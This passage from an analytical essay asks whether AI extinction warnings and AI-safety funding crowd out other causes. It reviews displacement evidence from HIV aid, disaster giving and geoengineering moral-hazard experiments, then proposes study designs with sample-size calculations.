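Some funding losses in these fields have causes other than AI. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field after reviewing its strategy. This was two years before the extinction warnings. Someone who compared nuclear funding in 2020 and 2024 might blame AI for a drop that resulted from MacArthur's earlier decision. Berger's letter also mentions governments' retreat from development aid, which has reduced global health funding for reasons unrelated to AI.

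Some funds, however, have narrowed their focus to AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported work on the long-term future since 2017, closed in August 2026, and its parent organisation replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over certain kinds of grant, so growing interest in AI is only one possible explanation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money mainly to reduce existential risk from AI, has made a small move the other way. In 2026 it added funding rounds for climate change and animal welfare, each worth $2 million to $4 million, compared with $63 million for its main round.

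To separate these causes, a researcher would need the minutes of foundation meetings as well as the funding totals. If trustees rejected a nuclear proposal because they wanted the money for AI, that is displacement. If they had already lost confidence in their nuclear programme and turned to AI next, the proposal would have failed anyway.

### Did HIV funding displace other health aid?

A similar dispute arose in global health when aid for HIV/AIDS grew rapidly. The political scientist Jeremy Shiffman examined aid for HIV, population programmes, health systems and infectious disease control from 1992 to 2005. HIV's share grew quickly while aid for population programmes stagnated, but total aid for health and population quadrupled. He concluded in 2008 that some displacement had probably occurred, and that the growth in total aid had lessened it.

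In *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?* (2011), Lordan, Tang and Carmignani tested whether more HIV aid was associated with less aid for tuberculosis, malaria, health systems and other health problems. They found displacement for malaria and health systems but not for tuberculosis, and considered the effect on malaria large. An average across all diseases would have hidden that difference. Their result is less secure than one from a natural experiment, because donors might have cut a country's malaria aid for unrelated reasons while its HIV aid rose.

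Work on different problems can require the same skilled workers as well as the same money. In *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery*, Grépin (2012) studied health services in sub-Saharan Africa between 2003 and 2010. She found that HIV aid reduced childhood immunisation in some countries, especially those with the fewest health workers, but may have increased some maternal services, such as prenatal blood tests. An HIV programme can hire away nurses who vaccinate children, but its laboratories can also run other blood tests. Similarly, AI safety may harm biosecurity by competing for the same few specialists and help it by funding research that both fields can use.

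### Do donations after a disaster reduce other giving?

The best evidence on private donations comes from *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2020), which used tornadoes as a natural experiment because nobody can predict where one will strike and each devastates only a small area. In the United States, 327 tornadoes each killed at least one person between 2002 and 2017. Deryugina and Marx compared tax records across postal districts and years, focusing on people who lived in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path. These people had heard about the disaster but had not lost their homes.

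For each death, donations from these districts rose by about $2.21 million. The standard error is $1.09 million, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $4.3 million. If people had only moved their usual gifts from one charity to another, total donations would not have risen. Charities near the tornado received about $740,000 more per death. Donations to charities near the donors, which had the most to lose, did not fall significantly. An earlier version of Deryugina and Marx's paper ruled out a substitution rate above 16%, which is a displacement rate of 0.16.

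The tax records Deryugina and Marx used show donations only from households that itemise their deductions, which is about 30% of households. Those households make about 84% of individual donations by value, but poorer households may have less flexible budgets. Deryugina and Marx also could not test whether donors gave less to charities in other states.

Displacement can be easier to see over shorter periods. Deryugina and Marx cite Scharf, Smith and Wilhelm, who studied donors in Britain after six international disaster appeals. The appeals changed the timing of donations to other charities but did not reduce their total over 20 weeks. Many laboratory experiments find that a chance to give to one charity reduces giving to another, perhaps because participants have only a small sum to divide and a few minutes to do it.

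Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that causes also compete for donations outside the laboratory. In the six weeks after foreign disasters, donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% while political donations fell by 18.8%. Dividing one percentage by the other doesn't give the political dollars lost for each dollar the Red Cross gained, because people may have been giving very different amounts to each. It is also unclear how much of the political money returned after six weeks.

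Donations after a tornado are a poor model for AI safety funding in one important respect. They come in a burst while the tornado is in the news, whereas AI safety organisations ask large donors for support every year. A family that gives an extra $100 after a disaster can probably spend less on something else that month. A foundation that commits $70 million to a research group over two years is more likely to have to take the money from another programme, unless its endowment is growing.

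### When is it right to move the money?

Even full displacement can be good if the new work is worth more than the old. The useful comparison is between what the next dollar, or the next person, would achieve in each use. Suppose a foundation has $4 million a year for work on AI risk and nuclear risk, and estimates how many lives each successive million would save on average:

| | AI risk | Nuclear risk |
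|---|---|---|
| First million | 90 | 60 |
| Second million | 70 | 50 |
| Third million | 40 | 45 |
| Fourth million | 20 | 30 |

It currently spends $1 million on AI and $3 million on nuclear risk, which saves 245 lives. Moving $1 million from nuclear risk to AI would give up the 45 lives saved by the third nuclear million and gain 70, for a total of 270. Moving another million would be a mistake because it would give up 50 lives to gain 40, even though AI grants would by then save an average of 80 lives per million and nuclear grants only 55.

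Suppose the foundation has overestimated the danger from AI, and every figure in the AI column should be halved. The first move would then give up 45 lives to gain 35. The critics would be right to call it a distraction, even though the trustees had made the same calculation in good faith. A survey of where the money went would give the same results in both cases.

Richards and his colleagues asked whether extra funding for the effects of AI on labour was really less important than work on existential risk. They were right to ask about extra funding, because someone can think that extinction by AI is the worst danger and still give the next grant to nuclear security, if the best AI projects already have funding. It can also be worth spending a little on an improbable danger such as an asteroid strike, if the first few telescopes are cheap and would find most of the large asteroids.

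Coefficient Giving tries to apply this reasoning. In 2026 it halved the standard for its global health grants, so that a programme could qualify by saving a year of healthy life for $100. By its own scale, the previous limit would have been about $50. It increased its commitment to GiveWell partly because it wanted the last dollar spent there to do about as much good as the last dollar in its own health programmes. Comparing health with AI is much harder, because researchers can measure whether bed nets reduce deaths but not whether a grant prevented an extinction. How a funder divides money between the two therefore depends heavily on its judgement.

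The case for moving money and people to AI risk also changes as funding grows. 80,000 Hours chose to concentrate on AI in 2025 partly because little work had gone into reducing the risks. Funding has more than tripled since then, by Manifund's figures, which probably makes the next dollar less valuable. The next capable person may be worth more, since Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. But nuclear security also needs capable people, and one fewer organisation is now looking for them.

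## Does the prospect of one solution weaken the others?

If people expect a remedy for a problem soon, they have less reason to work on it now. This could weaken the response to a danger even if nobody moves money to another cause. Researchers have tested the idea most thoroughly in climate policy, usually by asking about solar geoengineering. This would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. It would mask the warming from greenhouse gases without dealing with its causes, as the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* explains.

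### Why "moral hazard" is a loose name

In climate policy, mitigation deterrence is the weakening of efforts to reduce emissions because people expect a later remedy. Climate Analytics' *Solar radiation modification* makes this accusation against solar geoengineering, arguing that spending time and resources on it distracts from the urgent need to halve emissions by 2030.

Many people call this moral hazard, a term from insurance. A homeowner with fire insurance may take fewer precautions because the insurer will pay for most of the damage. Solar geoengineering has no insurer, so countries that emitted too much would live with the consequences themselves, although poorer countries and later generations would also suffer many of them. Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, compare the problem to a lack of self-control and object that the term makes any trade-off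 between geoengineering and emissions cuts look like a moral failing.

Some trade-offs between solutions are sensible. If a sea wall will keep out half of a town's floods, the town can reasonably spend less on moving houses uphill. It makes a mistake only if it spends as though the wall will keep out all of them. McLaren (2016), in *Mitigation deterrence and the "moral hazard" of solar radiation management*, stresses both how far geoengineering could replace emissions cuts and how far people think it could.

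### Does the public slacken?

For *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) recruited Americans online in March 2022 to read short texts on three current topics, without telling them that the study was about the climate. Everyone read about abortion and gene editing. The remaining text was about solar geoengineering for 910 people, ordinary ways to cut emissions for 678, and racism for 696. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could keep the money or give it to a climate charity or one of two other charities.

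| Outcome | Read about racism | Read about cutting emissions | Read about geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to reduce own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

None of the differences between the geoengineering group and the racism group was statistically significant. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also ran equivalence tests and concluded that reading about geoengineering changed the share of people who donated by less than 5 percentage points and support for a carbon tax by less than 0.21 points.

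These limits are loose because only about 15% of people donated to the climate charity, so a fall of 5 points would mean losing a third of the donors. The standard error implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 2.7 points to a rise of about 3.9, and even a fall of 2.7 points would mean losing nearly one donor in five. The experiment is good evidence against a collapse in support, but it doesn't rule out displacement large enough to matter to a climate charity.

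In the last row of the table, people who read about cutting emissions intended to do more themselves than people who read about geoengineering, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo do not count this as deterrence, because people who read about geoengineering intended to do about as much as those who read nothing about the climate. That is a fair reason to conclude that hearing about geoengineering doesn't put people off. But if a newspaper has room for only one climate story and runs one on geoengineering, its readers miss a story about cutting emissions that might have encouraged them to do more.

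A much larger experiment had a similar complication. For *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner (2024) placed Facebook advertisements for a large American environmental nonprofit, which about 340,000 users saw. In the first round, some advertisements were about whether clean technology could help address climate change, and others were about whether solar geoengineering could. Users were about equally likely to "like" the nonprofit's page after seeing either.

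In a later round, about 91,000 users saw advertisements inviting them to sign up for a newsletter. One advertisement was only about cutting emissions. The other four described solar geoengineering or ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air, such as machines.

| Political leaning | Signed up after emissions advertisement | Signed up after the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 2.06% | 0.89% to 1.32% |
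| Moderate | 1.34% | 0.57% to 0.90% |
| Conservative | 0.75% | 0.51% to 0.65% |

The falls among liberals and moderates are large, and most are unlikely to be due to chance. Merk and Wagner describe them as crowding out, although their paper's title includes the phrase "little effect". But the falls are hard to interpret. Two of the four advertisements asked people to help the nonprofit explore the new remedies, so people who ignored them may have preferred cutting emissions, which is the opposite of deterrence. The other two warned readers not to be distracted by the remedies and were longer than the simple appeal to cut emissions, so they may just have been worse advertisements. The results were mixed in a final round with the same messages, in which users only had to "like" a page.

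More recent work supports the view that neutral information about geoengineering does little to reduce support for cutting emissions. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025) reports an experiment on 2,509 Americans that found no average effect. People who read about geoengineering were more inclined to see climate change as a daunting problem that can't be solved without cutting emissions. Optimism about geoengineering may reduce support more than information about it does. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* describes an experiment in which support for emissions cuts fell when people read that geoengineering was a "great solution" needing little else, but not when they read a neutral account.

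### Games with a shared disaster

Unlike governments, people reading alone on a screen do not have to think about what others will do. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) had 120 students play a game in groups of three for 15 rounds. In each round, players received 100 units of experimental money and chose how much to invest in protecting the group from a disaster. Everyone benefited from each player's investment, so each had a reason to let the others pay.

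All the groups played this game for the first five rounds. Some then continued as before, while others gained a free technology that they could use after seeing how much the group had invested. The technology reduced the remaining losses but could not eliminate them. The highest level of use that any player chose applied to the whole group, and using too much or too little was costly.

| Average investment | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–15 |
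|---|---|---|
| Never had geoengineering | 47.7 | 32.6 |
| Had geoengineering from round 6 | 48.1 | 41.0 |

Investment in mitigation fell in both versions, as it usually does in such games, but it fell less when geoengineering was available. Someone who watched only the group with geoengineering might have blamed the technology for the decline that followed its arrival. The comparison suggests that geoengineering kept investment about 8 units higher than it would otherwise have been.

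Fear of geoengineering may explain this. Players used about 25% more of it than was best for the group, usually because the player who wanted the most set the level for everyone. The others could invest more at the start to reduce both the need for geoengineering and the harm from its overuse.

In *Climate Games*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024) describe a game that separates the public from policymakers. Four "citizens" started with 100 cents each and would lose everything in a disaster unless they contributed 160 cents between them. A fifth player, the "policymaker", had 60 cents at stake and could not contribute, but could use geoengineering at no cost. Geoengineering had between a 10% and a 90% chance of preventing the disaster by itself, and the group was no worse off if it failed. The policymaker knew the exact chance, while the citizens learned only whether the policymaker had used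 it.

Citizens contributed about the same amount whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering. Policymakers still acted as if using it would make citizens contribute less. Geoengineering was free to use, and 99% of policymakers used it when it had a 90% chance of working, but only 39% did when the chance was 10%. This fits Andrews and colleagues' explanation, because a policymaker with a weak remedy still needed the citizens' money and had more to lose if they stopped paying. Andrews and colleagues first published the game in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022). The "mitigation" in the title includes geoengineering, which was the only kind that players held back.

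A survey of the citizens would not have shown that the group had lost one of its protections. Real decision-makers could also make the opposite mistake. A minister who thinks a promised technology will satisfy voters might drop a carbon tax that those voters still support. The game did not test this, and its policymakers were people recruited online who played for cents.

Evidence about experts is limited. In *Do climate engineering experts display moral-hazard behaviour?*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2018) asked specialists how they would divide a climate budget. Geoengineering experts did not give less to mitigation than other climate experts did. But ministers and oil executives have different interests from scientists. In SRM360's *Emissions survey*, an informal poll of 29 people in the field in November 2025, respondents disagreed about whether geoengineering would delay emissions cuts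 or speed them up.

### When campaigners resisted adaptation

Some environmentalists once treated adaptation to climate change much as the policymakers in the game treated geoengineering. Adaptation means reducing the damage from a changing climate, for instance by building flood defences or planting drought-resistant crops. In 1992 Al Gore, soon to become US vice president, called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything a kind of laziness. He and others feared adaptation would divert effort from cutting emissions. In 2013 he wrote that he had been wrong to resist it. He still thought opponents of emissions cuts would offer adaptation as an alternative, but he now saw a moral duty to pursue both.

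Governments came to accept adaptation too. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set binding targets for emissions and also required the government to plan for a warmer climate. The Paris Agreement of 2015 included goals for both. Global emissions kept rising after adaptation gained acceptance, while Britain's fell. We can't tell from either trend what would have happened if adaptation had remained unpopular, and SRM360's *Facts and Myths* acknowledges that nobody can know whether attention to adaptation reduced efforts to cut emissions.

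The dispute continues. Peeters (2025), in *Doubling down on emissions reductions*, argues that relying on adaptation, carbon removal and solar geoengineering probably does deter mitigation. Governments and companies still spend much less on adaptation than on cutting emissions, so adaptation cannot have directly taken a large share of the money. But the belief that people will cope could have made politicians complacent even if no money was diverted. Resistance to adaptation did more obvious harm, because communities that already needed flood defences had fewer allies.

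### A reason for delay

In Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024), Wagner said public opinion matters "a lot less than what vested interests want". An oil company that wants to avoid a carbon tax needs only a few legislators to agree that the tax can wait, even if the public still cares about the climate. In *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, he and Merk predicted that vested interests would exploit geoengineering as another reason to do too little, though they still supported research on it.

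No survey of the public can test this prediction, and finding someone who used the excuse would not confirm it. Suppose a senator votes against a carbon tax and says that geoengineering will make it unnecessary. If he would have voted the same way without that excuse, saying instead that the tax would eliminate jobs, then the prospect of geoengineering changed only the reason he gave.

British policy offers some evidence against a large effect. Writing in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker (2021) point out in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* that the Royal Society told the British government about geoengineering in a 2009 report and recommended £100 million of research. The government funded three solar geoengineering projects, which ended in 2014. Emissions fell by more than 30% after the report,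 and in 2019 Britain set a legally binding net-zero target. Bodansky and Parker concede that Britain might have cut emissions more, or less, if nobody had mentioned geoengineering.

They also describe a remedy that lost support because scientists investigated it. In 1988 researchers proposed adding iron to the ocean to feed algae, which would absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it to the depths. More than a dozen field experiments raised doubts about whether this would work and concerns about its side effects, and policymakers and funders turned to other methods. If opponents had prevented the experiments, people could have kept hoping for an easy solution.

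Geoengineering could also weaken other responses through prices, even if no one made excuses or became complacent. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) models this process. Less warming means less damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide, which justifies a lower carbon tax, and a lower tax reduces the reward for inventing clean energy or ways to remove carbon. In the main scenario, geoengineering holds back research on carbon removal until the atmosphere contains 706 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 430 today. The risk that geoengineering will suddenly stop, bringing back the warming it masked, makes removal more valuable again. These results come from an economic model, not observations, but experiments on attitudes would miss such an effect.

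### Will AI solve climate change?

Some people now expect AI to solve climate change. In 2024 Altman predicted that AI would make triumphs such as fixing the climate commonplace. Bill Gates presented AI as a key technology for climate solutions in a memo before the COP30 climate summit in 2025. He also wanted less emphasis on near-term emissions goals, but mainly because he thought health and farming in poor countries needed more help.

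Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, came closer to using AI as a reason to relax. Speaking about AI's growing demand for energy at a conference in Washington in October 2024, he said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

The evidence behind such hopes is often weak. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi examined prominent claims about AI's benefits for the climate and found that 26% cited published academic research and 36% cited no evidence. Most of the claims were about older, specialised kinds of AI, which use far less energy than the systems behind chatbots. The newer systems may still help, but people are defending their energy use by pointing to what the older ones have achieved.

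Dotson (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* that waiting would be a mistake even if AI did eventually produce a breakthrough, because long-term warming depends on cumulative emissions. Dotson, who models energy systems for the Union of Concerned Scientists, compares two paths to zero emissions for the United States. Delaying and then cutting dramatically leads to more than four times the emissions of starting rapid cuts now.

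The ratio depends on how long the delay lasts. For a simpler example, suppose a country emits 5 billion tonnes a year and could reduce this steadily to zero over 25 years, but an AI breakthrough might let it stop emitting altogether after ten years.

| Plan | Breakthrough after 10 years | No breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Start cutting now | 40 billion tonnes | 62.5 billion tonnes |
| Wait 10 years | 50 billion tonnes | 112.5 billion tonnes |

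A country that starts cutting emissions now can still use the breakthrough if it comes, so starting now is better whether or not it does. A country that waits and gets the breakthrough will have emitted less than one that cuts steadily without it, but that comparison wrongly assumes a country must choose between cutting now and using the breakthrough. Waiting could be better only if the cuts delayed the breakthrough, and in this example a delay of about four years would be enough.

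Wind farms and electric cars do not slow down AI research, so Schmidt's argument gives no reason to build fewer of them. Limiting electricity for data centres might slow that research. Dotson cites a projection that data centres could use nearly 13% of American electricity by 2028, and expects gas to supply most of the new demand under current policies. Whether such a limit would be worthwhile depends on how much it would delay useful discoveries, which nobody can estimate well.

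The strongest reply to Dotson is that AI might find a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide, which could reverse some earlier emissions. Removal would not undo the damage from storms and heatwaves in the meantime. *The Geoengineering Put* also points out that removal has to keep pace with new emissions as well as draw down the old ones, and that it encourages more emissions by lowering the carbon price.

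Dotson also argues that climate policy lacks political will rather than technology, and that AI cannot supply that will. He is less convincing here, because he credits falling costs for the rapid growth of solar and wind power. If AI made clean energy even cheaper, governments would need less political will to adopt it.

Researchers do not seem to have tested whether the promise of AI makes people or governments less willing to cut emissions. Schmidt's remark shows that an influential person has made the argument, not that a government has acted on it.

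### Hope for a technical solution to alignment

A similar worry applies to the dangers of AI itself. A legislator who expects alignment research to succeed might see little need to regulate AI or slow its development, so people in AI safety could weaken their own cause by sounding hopeful.

There is no direct evidence that this has happened. Nobody appears to have run an experiment on whether reading about progress in alignment changes people's views on regulation, or to have traced the failure of a bill to hopes about alignment.

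The indirect evidence is weak and mixed. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that July. Such a promise could make a law seem unnecessary. But OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and opponents of regulation have had many arguments that do not depend on alignment, such as Altman's appeal to American leadership and Newsom's appeal to innovation.

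Many supporters of alignment research also want regulation or a slower pace. The 2023 pause letter asked laboratories to use a six-month pause to develop shared safety protocols, so its signatories wanted delay partly to allow time for technical work. The voluntary 2026 White House accord looks more like a case of alignment work replacing regulation, since it asks companies to monitor their models' alignment, but Trump had opposed stricter rules long before he signed it.

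Technical progress can also speed up AI development without making anyone complacent. Christiano helped develop the method of training AI systems from human feedback, which he saw as a step towards alignment. The method also helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract millions of customers. A system that follows instructions is safer in some ways, but it is also easier to sell. Similarly, geoengineering in the economic model makes each tonne of emissions less harmful, which reduces the incentive to cut emissions.

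### What carries over from climate to AI

The reassuring experiments on public attitudes to geoengineering are a poor guide to AI alignment. Many people dislike the idea of spraying particles into the sky, which gives them a reason to cut emissions so that nobody has to do it. Alignment has no such drawback, so people are unlikely to demand slower AI development to avoid it. News of an alignment breakthrough would probably have an effect more like that of describing geoengineering as a "great solution", which did reduce support for emissions cuts.

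The argument about vested interests carries over better from climate policy to AI. AI companies develop both the dangerous systems and many of the methods for controlling them, and they know more than outsiders about how well those methods work. A company that wants to avoid a licensing law could therefore offer its own alignment research as a reason to wait. Testing whether legislators would accept this reason is as hard as it is in climate policy.

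Regulators would also find it harder to judge how far they could rely on alignment research. Scientists can measure emissions in tonnes and warming in degrees, but they have no comparable measure of how well aligned an AI system is. They cannot yet say whether alignment research will prevent half of the harm from AI or nearly all of it.

Dotson's argument about accumulation applies only in part to AI. Carbon dioxide released this year will warm the planet for centuries, whereas a company can usually withdraw a dangerous model, unless it has let people download copies. The comparison between acting now and waiting is still useful. A country can regulate AI and also benefit from alignment research, so waiting makes sense only if regulation would delay that research. A badly designed law might delay it by keeping researchers away from the newest models, though slower development might give them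 more time to study each one.

Fear of complacency can also do harm. If campaigners for regulation play down real progress in alignment, or discourage funders from supporting it, they make the same mistake as the policymakers who withheld a free remedy.

Even a solution that worked completely would leave other problems unsolved. Solar geoengineering, for example, would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic. Alignment would likewise leave people free to use obedient AI systems to do harm. A perfectly aligned chatbot might help a swindler write to thousands of pensioners, and hiring software that did exactly what a prejudiced employer wanted would reject people unfairly.

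## What study would settle the question?

No single study would settle the question, because talk of extinction might displace attention to present harms in newspapers but not in legislatures, or in laboratories but not in foundations. Researchers could answer most of it with four studies. They could have people divide a budget after reading about extinction, and compare the effects of warnings that made the front page with those of warnings displaced by news of an earthquake. They could also follow scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant for AI safety, and track how regulators and foundations use their staff's time. Nobody seems to have done any of these studies for AI.

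### What to agree on first

Critics and defenders of extinction warnings would first need to agree on an outcome both could check, such as how much money foundation staff assign to work on present harms. They would also need to agree on a comparison, such as between staff who read about extinction and staff who read about something unrelated.

The hardest thing to agree on is the smallest displacement that would matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of reform in statistics, recommends choosing this threshold before seeing the data and justifying it on practical grounds. Researchers sometimes have to use a conventional threshold instead. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, used a tenth of a standard deviation because the team found no clear basis for another figure.

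Displacement does offer a practical basis. Suppose both sides accept that a foundation should rethink how it talks about extinction if every $10 of added work on existential risk costs at least $1 of work on present harms. The threshold is then a displacement rate of 0.1, and they can decide in advance how to read any result:

| 90% interval for the displacement rate | Agreed reading |
|---|---|
| −0.05 to 0.06 | Too small to matter, so the critics concede |
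| 0.02 to 0.08 | Real but too small to matter, so the critics concede |
| 0.04 to 0.30 | Real but possibly trivial, so nobody concedes |
| 0.15 to 0.40 | Large enough to matter, so the defenders concede |

An ordinary significance test would find an effect in each of the last three rows and could not tell them apart.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo set such a rule before their geoengineering experiment. They would count it as strong evidence of moral hazard if reading about geoengineering reduced both support for climate policy and climate-friendly behaviour, as weak evidence if it reduced only one, and as evidence against moral hazard if they detected neither reduction. Their study was large and included equivalence tests, but anyone copying the rule should drop its last part, because a small study will usually detect nothing even if the effect is real.

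Publishing the plan in advance also makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis later. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* cites research in which 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of papers whose authors had registered their hypotheses and methods with a journal beforehand. But even honest analysts can disagree. The review describes a project in which 73 teams tested the same hypothesis on the same data and reached widely varying conclusions. If researchers cannot assign people at random in a displacement study, several teams should analyse the data independently.

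### Dividing a budget

In the budget experiment, each participant would read one article, about either extinction by AI, present AI harms or an unrelated subject such as archaeology. They would then divide $100 between existential risk from AI, present AI harms, climate change and schools. To give the choices real consequences, the researchers could donate the money as chosen for one in every hundred decisions.

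Half of the participants in each group would have to divide exactly $100. The others could increase the total by giving up part of their own payment, or reduce it and keep the difference. The results might look like this:

| Average amount | Fixed total, archaeology | Fixed total, extinction | Adjustable total, archaeology | Adjustable total, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from AI | $10 | $16 | $10 | $18 |
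| Present AI harms | $20 | $19 | $20 | $21 |
| Climate change | $30 | $27 | $30 | $29 |
| Schools | $40 | $38 | $40 | $40 |
| Total | $100 | $100 | $100 | $108 |

With a fixed total, the other three causes together must lose exactly what existential risk gains, so we learn nothing from their combined loss of $6, but it matters which causes lose the money. Here present harms lose $1, a displacement rate of 0.17, and climate change loses $3, a rate of 0.5. With an adjustable total, present harms gain $1 while existential risk gains $8, so the rate is about −0.13. A legislature with 60 days in session is more like the people with a fixed total, and a newly rich donor is more like those with an adjustable one.

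The people who read about present harms represent the readers of a newspaper that ran that story instead of the one on extinction. If they gave $26 to present harms when the total was fixed, replacing their article with the one on extinction would reduce giving to present harms by $7, not $1.

Participants who guess the study's purpose may try to please the researchers or defy them. Adding texts on unrelated topics, as Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo did, would help disguise that purpose.

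### How many people?

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, using the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula, which appears in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), gives the number of people needed in each group:

2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. Halving that difference would quadruple the required sample size.

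Showing that any difference is smaller than 0.1 standard deviations takes slightly more people. With the approximation that Shieh (2016) gives in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, the number in each group is

2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,710

That figure assumes the article has no effect. If it reduces the amount for present harms by 0.05 standard deviations, the study needs about 4,950 people in each group to distinguish that reduction from one of 0.1.

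With three articles and two kinds of budget, the new study would need six groups of 1,710 people, or roughly 10,300 in total. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo excluded 216 of their 2,500 participants for failing attention or comprehension checks. At that rate, the new study would need to recruit about 11,250 people, slightly more than the 10,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments. To learn whether an adjustable budget changes the article's effect by 0.1 standard deviations, researchers would need about 3,140 people in each group, because they would be comparing two uncertain differences.

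But a tenth of a standard deviation may be too wide a margin. Suppose donations to address present harms have a standard deviation of $15. A loss of 0.1 standard deviations is then $1.50, and if the article increases donations to reduce existential risk by $6, the displacement rate is 0.25. To rule out a rate of 0.1, the researchers must rule out a loss of 60 cents, or 0.04 standard deviations, which takes about 10,700 people per group.

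Making the treatment more persuasive would cost less than recruiting a larger sample. If participants read several articles over a week and allocated $12 more to reducing existential risk, instead of $6 more, a crowding-out rate of 0.1 would mean a loss of $1.20 for other causes, and about 2,700 people per group would be enough.

Legislative staff and grant officers should do the experiment separately from the public, since they make the decisions that critics worry about. Policymakers and citizens behaved differently in the geoengineering game, so officials may not respond as the public does here. There are far fewer officials to recruit, though, and with 300 in each group the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more. Having each official divide several budgets would help, because the average of ten answers varies less than a single answer.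 Legislative staff could divide hearing days instead of dollars.

### Warnings that other news buried

Researchers could study how a month of headlines affects a legislature, which online experiments can't show, by adapting Eisensee and Strömberg's method of using competing news as a natural experiment. They would first list every warning of extinction that meets a written rule, such as a letter signed by at least 100 scientists or a public resignation from a leading AI company. For each warning, they would measure how much unrelated news filled the following week and how many articles mentioned extinction by AI. They would then count articles, hearings and bills on present harms over the next month and the next year.

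This method assumes that the competing news affects later work on present harms only by reducing coverage of the extinction warning. That could easily be wrong, because an earthquake that displaces front-page stories about extinction may also displace stories about deepfakes.

Weeks without any warning can help to correct for this. Suppose the average number of articles about present harms in the following month is:

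| | Quiet news | Busy news |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of extinction | 94 | 96 |
| No warning | 100 | 90 |

When there is no warning, busy news reduces coverage of present harms by 10 articles. If burying a warning had no effect, busy news should therefore have reduced the 94 articles to 84. The actual figure was 96, so burying the warning saved 12 articles. If busy news also eliminated 40 articles about extinction, the displacement rate is 12/40, or 0.3. Comparing only the 94 and the 96 would give 2/40, or 0.05, and make displacement seem negligible.

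The correction assumes that busy news reduces coverage of present harms by the same 10 articles whether or not there has been a warning. This assumption is more believable for a sports final or a foreign earthquake than for a war, which might occupy a congressional committee for months. Organisers of open letters may also avoid busy days, so the best events to study are surprises that happen after the organisers have set a date.

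The main weakness is the small number of warnings. Eisensee and Strömberg studied thousands of disasters, whereas a list of prominent extinction warnings might have several dozen entries. That may be enough to detect a large effect on news coverage, but probably not to learn much about the effect on bills, which are much rarer than articles.

Researchers could also arrange news coverage themselves. For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) recruited 48 mostly small media outlets. Groups of these outlets wrote articles on subjects the researchers had approved and published them on dates the researchers chose at random. Over the following week, Twitter users wrote 13,166 additional posts about the broad policy areas the articles covered. The increase in each area was about 63% of a normal day's posts.

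In a displacement version, outlets would write about extinction in randomly chosen weeks, and researchers would count posts about deepfakes, biased software and climate change as well as extinction. Because the weeks are random, this design needs no assumptions about earthquakes. King and colleagues' replication data are public, so if the data cover several policy areas in the same weeks, researchers could already check whether discussion of one area fell when discussion of another rose. But articles in small outlets are unlikely to change what Congress does, so this design would mainly test public discussion.

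### Researchers on either side of a funding line

Suppose a funder scores 400 proposals for AI safety research on a 100-point scale and funds every one that scores above 70. A researcher who scored 71 is probably much like one who scored 69, and the difference in their scores may be due to a reviewer's mood. Comparing researchers just above the cutoff with those just below it is therefore close to running a randomized experiment.

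The study would follow everyone who scored between 65 and 75, from two years before the decision to five years after. Papers, preprints, grants and the topics of their doctoral students would show what they worked on. Interviews would have to show what they stopped doing, because a project that someone abandons after three months leaves no publication. Over the first three years, their time might divide like this:

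| Average years spent on | Just above the line | Just below the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1.8 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| AI ethics | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Other research | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Teaching and everything else | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

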